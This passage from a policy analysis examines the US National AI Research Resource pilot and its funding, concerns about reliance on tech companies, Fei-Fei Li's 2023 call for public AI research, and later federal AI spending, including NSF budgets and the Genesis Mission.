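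### How $7 million a year compares with the plan

NSF's award for the operations center comes to $7 million a year and pays for coordination. Under the call for proposals, the center may not use it to buy or run the machines that researchers work on, or to hold competitions for funding such resources. The award is less than 2% of the $433 million that the task force had in mind, but comparing the two is unfair because most of the task force's figure was for computing and data.

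The task force's operating entity is a closer match, since it was also meant to coordinate resources that others supplied. At $55 million to $65 million a year, it would have cost about eight or nine times as much as the San Diego center. Even this comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because separately funded teams still do part of the pilot's work. But the task force expected the entity to run a much larger system.

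The task force wanted Congress to provide $375 million a year for the resources themselves, spread over several agencies. The NAIRR has no equivalent fund and depends on machines that agencies already support and on company donations. Microsoft and Nvidia together pledged $50 million at the launch, which would have covered less than two months of that proposed budget.

### Dependence on technology companies

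The AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two research groups in New York, objected to the NAIRR in 2021, while the task force was still at work. They warned that a public resource built on commercial clouds would strengthen the companies it was supposed to counterbalance. Public money spent on cloud services would go to those companies, and researchers who learn on one company's tools tend to keep using them.

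Supporters reply that the companies' advantage would be even greater without shared resources. At the June 2026 committee meeting, Obernolte said that advanced research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network, a group that backs the Senate bill, argued that scientists need the NAIRR to evaluate AI models independently.

Colson's argument is strong for a publicly funded NAIRR but weaker for one that relies on donated computing. A researcher who finds a serious flaw in a company's model may be using that company's credits, and the company can decide not to renew them. Even if this rarely happens, it could affect which projects people propose. The task force's plan was less exposed to this problem because federal agencies would have paid for the resources and could have bought them from several kinds of provider, including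 universities. The critics' case has therefore grown stronger since 2021, as Congress has turned from public funding toward donations. Technology trade groups, including TechNet and the Business Software Alliance, support the Senate bill. Their support doesn't make it a bad bill, but it suggests that the industry does not see the NAIRR as much of a threat.

### Would it mainly help universities like Stanford?

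Another worry is that the NAIRR could mainly benefit universities that are already well equipped. They have experienced grant writers and engineers who know how to use a supercomputer, so they are likely to do well in competitions for computing time. Two of the task force's twelve members also came from the universities that now run the operations center. NSF held an open competition for the award, and both universities have long experience with such systems, but the result keeps the work among established institutions.

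The task force shared the worry. It listed well-resourced universities, alongside large companies, as places where computing power was already concentrated, and it made greater diversity of talent one of the NAIRR's four goals. It also planned training and support for beginners, which the operations center will offer. These should help the biologist at the small college more than they help a Stanford laboratory.

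But NSF's current list of goals no longer mentions diversity. It instead includes expanding the AI workforce, which NSF could do without reaching any poorly equipped colleges. Having users in all 50 states is weak evidence that the resource reaches these colleges, since every state has at least one large research university. A breakdown of computing time by type of institution would show whether it does, and would fit well in the annual reports that both current bills require.

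### What a law would add

NSF has run the pilot for almost three years without a law establishing the NAIRR, so the program evidently does not need one to operate, but it lacks protection. Biden's order created the pilot, and Trump's revocation of that order could have ended it. The operations center's funding depends on its performance, NSF's priorities and the "availability of funds", and no statute obliges NSF to replace the center if it closes.

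The House substitute would expressly authorize other agencies to contribute money or resources to the NAIRR. Both current bills would let the NAIRR keep any fees it charged, which agencies must normally hand over to the Treasury. The bills would also guarantee some free access, although how much would depend on the money available.

Neither bill would provide that money or set a funding target for Congress. On the same day, however, the House Science Committee approved $20 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models. Obernolte considered even that amount "insufficient".

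In 2025, CRA had warned that if Congress ordered NSF to run the NAIRR but appropriated nothing for it, NSF would have to take the money from its other programs, and that private donations were unlikely to make up the difference. CRA asked computer scientists to consider whether a NAIRR on those terms was worth having.

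## Li's call for more public AI research, and federal spending since

In her written statement to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, Li called for "a coordinated moonshot effort" that would include research infrastructure such as the NAIRR and national laboratories working on the hardest problems, and would train a new generation of AI researchers. She had already told President Biden in June 2023 that the country was not prepared for AI and that the government needed a "moonshot mentality".

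Li did not say what the effort should cost. The task force had estimated the cost of the NAIRR, but nobody had done so for the laboratories or the training. Without a target, it is impossible to say whether the government has spent enough to meet her request. Later figures can still show whether public spending on AI research grew after 2023, including in the areas Li named.

### Li's count of breakthroughs

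Li's main evidence was the AI Index count of significant AI systems from 2022, but she mistakenly gave industry's 32 as the total. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), which used a database kept by the research group Epoch AI, lists 38: 32 from industry, three from academia, two from research collectives and one from a collaboration between industry and academia. Her mistake slightly overstated academia's share, as three of 32 instead of three of 38.

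Li also said that none of the breakthroughs came from government laboratories, but the index had no category for them. Its categories account for all 38 systems, so it did not class any as a government system, though it would not have shown a government laboratory's contribution to someone else's system. The count was also worldwide, and only 16 of the systems had an author at an American institution.

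The gap in model-building has since widened. The table draws on the 2023 edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), and the 2026 edition.

| Year of release | Industry | Academia | Industry and academia together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 32 | 3 | 1 |
| 2023 | 51 | 15 | 21 |
| 2025 | 87 | 1 | 5 |

Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its database, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Its criteria also favor companies somewhat, because a model can qualify by being widely used, and *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that companies have easier access to customers. Still, the criteria can't fully explain why only one of the 95 models in 2025 was academic. The 2026 edition has no government category either, and lists the two remaining models under "other".

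Li was right that companies build nearly all the leading AI models, but that doesn't mean they do nearly all the important research. Stanford HAI attributes 68% of the world's AI publications in 2024 to academia, 12% to government institutions and 11% to industry. Academia also produced more of the 100 most-cited papers than any other sector in each year from 2021 to 2024, while industry's number fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024.

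### Federal spending on AI research

Federal grants for AI research grew from about $4.0 billion in 2023, the year Li testified, to about $5.1 billion in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. But they had grown faster before the hearing, doubling from about $1.7 billion in 2021 to $3.4 billion in 2022. The Department of Health and Human Services and NSF each provided roughly 40% of the 2024 total.

These totals depend heavily on what counts as AI. NSF's share of the 2024 grants comes to about $1.9 billion, three times the $636 million in AI funding that NSF reported for fiscal 2024, which began two weeks after the hearing. NSF's figure comes from *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of its 2026 budget request.

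NSF's own figure for its AI spending rose to $965 million in fiscal 2025. The administration then requested $655 million for 2026, about a third less, and the same amount for 2027 in NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). NSF had not settled its 2026 figure when it published that request in April. The universities' association AAU had put the agency's AI spending at $700 million a year in its *NSF Brief February 2026* (2026).

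Congress did not raise NSF's budget in 2025, so the extra AI money that year must have come from other subjects or from counting more existing projects as AI. NSF warns that its AI figures may overlap with those for other programs. Compared with 2024, the 2026 request would cut AI funding in computer science from $342 million to $285 million, but raise it from $20 million to $50 million in biology and from $2 million to $24 million in the geosciences. Much of the increase in those two fields could come from labeling ordinary biology and geology as AI because it now uses AI.

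AI fares better than everything else in the 2027 request. NSF's regular budget would fall by 55%, from $8.75 billion to just under $4 billion. The computer science directorate would get $346 million, down from $933 million in 2025, and the social science directorate would get nothing. NSF expected to support 13,000 graduate students, down from 40,200. Li wanted public money largely because it trains people, so the drop in student support is the opposite of what she asked for.

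Congress has not approved cuts on this scale. It reduced NSF's budget by 3.4% for fiscal 2026, APS News (2026) reported. For 2027, a House subcommittee proposed $7 billion, a 20% cut, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026). The Senate's draft, published on November 12, would give NSF a modest increase, according to McKenzie's *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026). As of early December, the two chambers had not agreed, and temporary funding was due to run out on December 11.

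An appropriation doesn't guarantee that researchers receive the money. In the spring of 2026, OMB was unusually slow to release NSF's funds. APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026) found that NSF was making even fewer awards than in 2025, when the government canceled thousands of grants. In July, members of the House Science Committee asked Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants, and he said he did not know the details.

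### The Genesis Mission

The closest match to Li's request for national laboratories is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order required the Energy Department to connect its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform, where researchers could train AI models for science. The department also had to list at least 20 national challenges for the program to work on. NSF and other agencies take part. *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone* calls the mission an "all-of-government approach" to speeding up discovery with AI.

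As described, the program comes close to a coordinated effort in which national laboratories work on hard problems, but it mainly applies AI to other sciences, such as fusion and materials research. In 2023, Li complained that a few companies were shaping AI itself, without enough academics and government scientists taking part. Using AI to design a better battery is valuable, but it does little to correct that imbalance. The laboratories could also study how AI models behave and fail, which would be closer to what she described.

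The Genesis Mission launched without a defined budget. In July 2026, Kratsios told the House Science Committee that the government would spend $5 billion on AI for science. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported that the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that Kratsios expected total federal research funding to fall in 2027. Most of the $5 billion is therefore better described as redirected than new.

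### New programs without new money

The same is largely true of two smaller NSF programs. On July 22, NSF announced $83 million in awards for data systems that researchers can use alongside the NAIRR. On August 4, it announced a $100 million program of regional AI hubs, in which states, universities, companies and philanthropies would jointly give researchers and students access to compute and data. Both programs fit Li's request for infrastructure, and the hubs may attract non-federal money. But NSF is paying its share from a budget that Congress had just reduced.

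The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized $81 billion for NSF over five years, including $20 billion for a new directorate for technology and partnerships, but Congress never appropriated sums on that scale. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, found that NSF's main research account was the same size in 2026 as in 2024, about $7.2 billion. Within it, the new directorate's funding rose 46%, while the six older research directorates lost $860 million, or 16%. The new directorate's increase accounts for only about a third of that loss, so NSF was also moving money elsewhere.

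The government has made far more money available for buying AI than for studying it. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* puts the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts at $90.7 billion, or 98.9% of the federal total. Potential value is the most the government could pay under a contract, and actual spending may be much lower. Even so, the government's role as a customer, which Li wanted it to use responsibly, has grown much faster than its role as a research funder.

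### Public and private spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each planned more than $100 billion of capital spending for 2026, which is more than 11 times NSF's budget. Private investment in American AI, a separate measure, was $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*. Federal AI grants and contracts from 2013 to 2024 totaled about $20.4 billion.

Given these sums, Li's request can't realistically be read as a call for universities to match the leading companies' computing power. Congress is unlikely to pass a research budget large enough for that, and doubling NSF's AI funding would barely narrow the gap.

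Corporate capital spending and public grants are a poor guide to how much research each side does. Capital spending pays for buildings and equipment that last for years, and much of the equipment serves customers rather than researchers. Amazon's figure also includes warehouses. Grants mostly pay for people, who train students and publish their results. A better test of whether public funding is adequate would be how many good research projects fail for lack of money or compute.

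### Do universities need frontier-scale compute?

Raymond Perrault, who co-directed the AI Index, told IEEE Spectrum in 2023 that a big question was whether universities would get the resources to build large models "rather than tinker with models from the outside". There are good reasons for universities to build their own. Developers released 80 of 2025's 95 notable models without the training code, which makes it hard for outsiders to reproduce results or check claims about safety. Some questions, such as how a change in the training data affects a very large model, are almost impossible to study without training one.

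But many questions do not need a model of that size. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) than xAI's Grok 4. It matched Grok 4 on several benchmarks, and Stanford HAI credits careful selection of the training data. Researchers can also run and modify the models that companies release openly. Judging by the academic share of highly cited papers, universities seem to have remained productive without the computing power used for the largest models, although citations take years to accumulate and may not yet reflect the latest shortages.

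The case for shared, mid-sized machines seems stronger than the case for matching companies' computing power. They could train models large enough to be scientifically interesting, and they would support the independent testing that federal buyers need. NSF has been building one in Texas, the Horizon supercomputer, which was due to begin operating in 2026. NSF expects it to be more than 100 times as powerful for AI work as the system it replaces. Researchers anywhere in the country can apply to use it. The 2027 budget request includes construction money for Horizon despite cuts elsewhere, but universities will get limited use from it if they can't pay students to run experiments.

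### Li's later statements

Li continued to defend academic research after the hearing, sometimes by opposing regulation. In August 2024 she wrote in Fortune against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take steps to prevent severe harm. She argued that it would hurt universities and open-source developers, who depend on models that others release. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, Li co-led a group of experts advising the state. The group's final report in June 2025 recommended that developers disclose more about their models and let outsiders evaluate them, much like what she had asked of federal vendors.

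By 2026 Li also had a large commercial stake in AI. She was running World Labs, which she had co-founded to develop AI that understands three-dimensional space. The company raised $1 billion that February.

In June 2026 Li told Scientific American that federal investment in science had not increased for many years, and that compute, data and talent were rapidly concentrating in the private sector. She called this "not sustainable in the long term" (Nuwer, 2026, *Fei-Fei Li*). NSF's research account was flat, as her point about federal money suggests, but its AI grants had grown strongly through 2024. She also wanted better science teaching in schools, because limits on immigration meant the country needed more homegrown talent. Stanford HAI found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, which supports her concern.

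Two months later, Li warned in a Bloomberg interview that a backlash against AI in the United States would hurt everyone. According to *“AI教母”李飞飞罕见发声* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, she partly blamed scientists for communicating badly with the public and wanted the country to set an example of AI's economic value. In 2023 she had given the senators a more balanced account of benefits and harms.

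Li still thinks that companies hold too much of what AI research needs, and that the government should pay for more of the work they neglect, but her requests have become broader and less specific. She spoke to Scientific American about schools, basic science and the use of AI across other disciplines, and did not mention the NAIRR or a moonshot. The Genesis Mission fits her interest in using AI across other disciplines better than it fits what she told the Senate.
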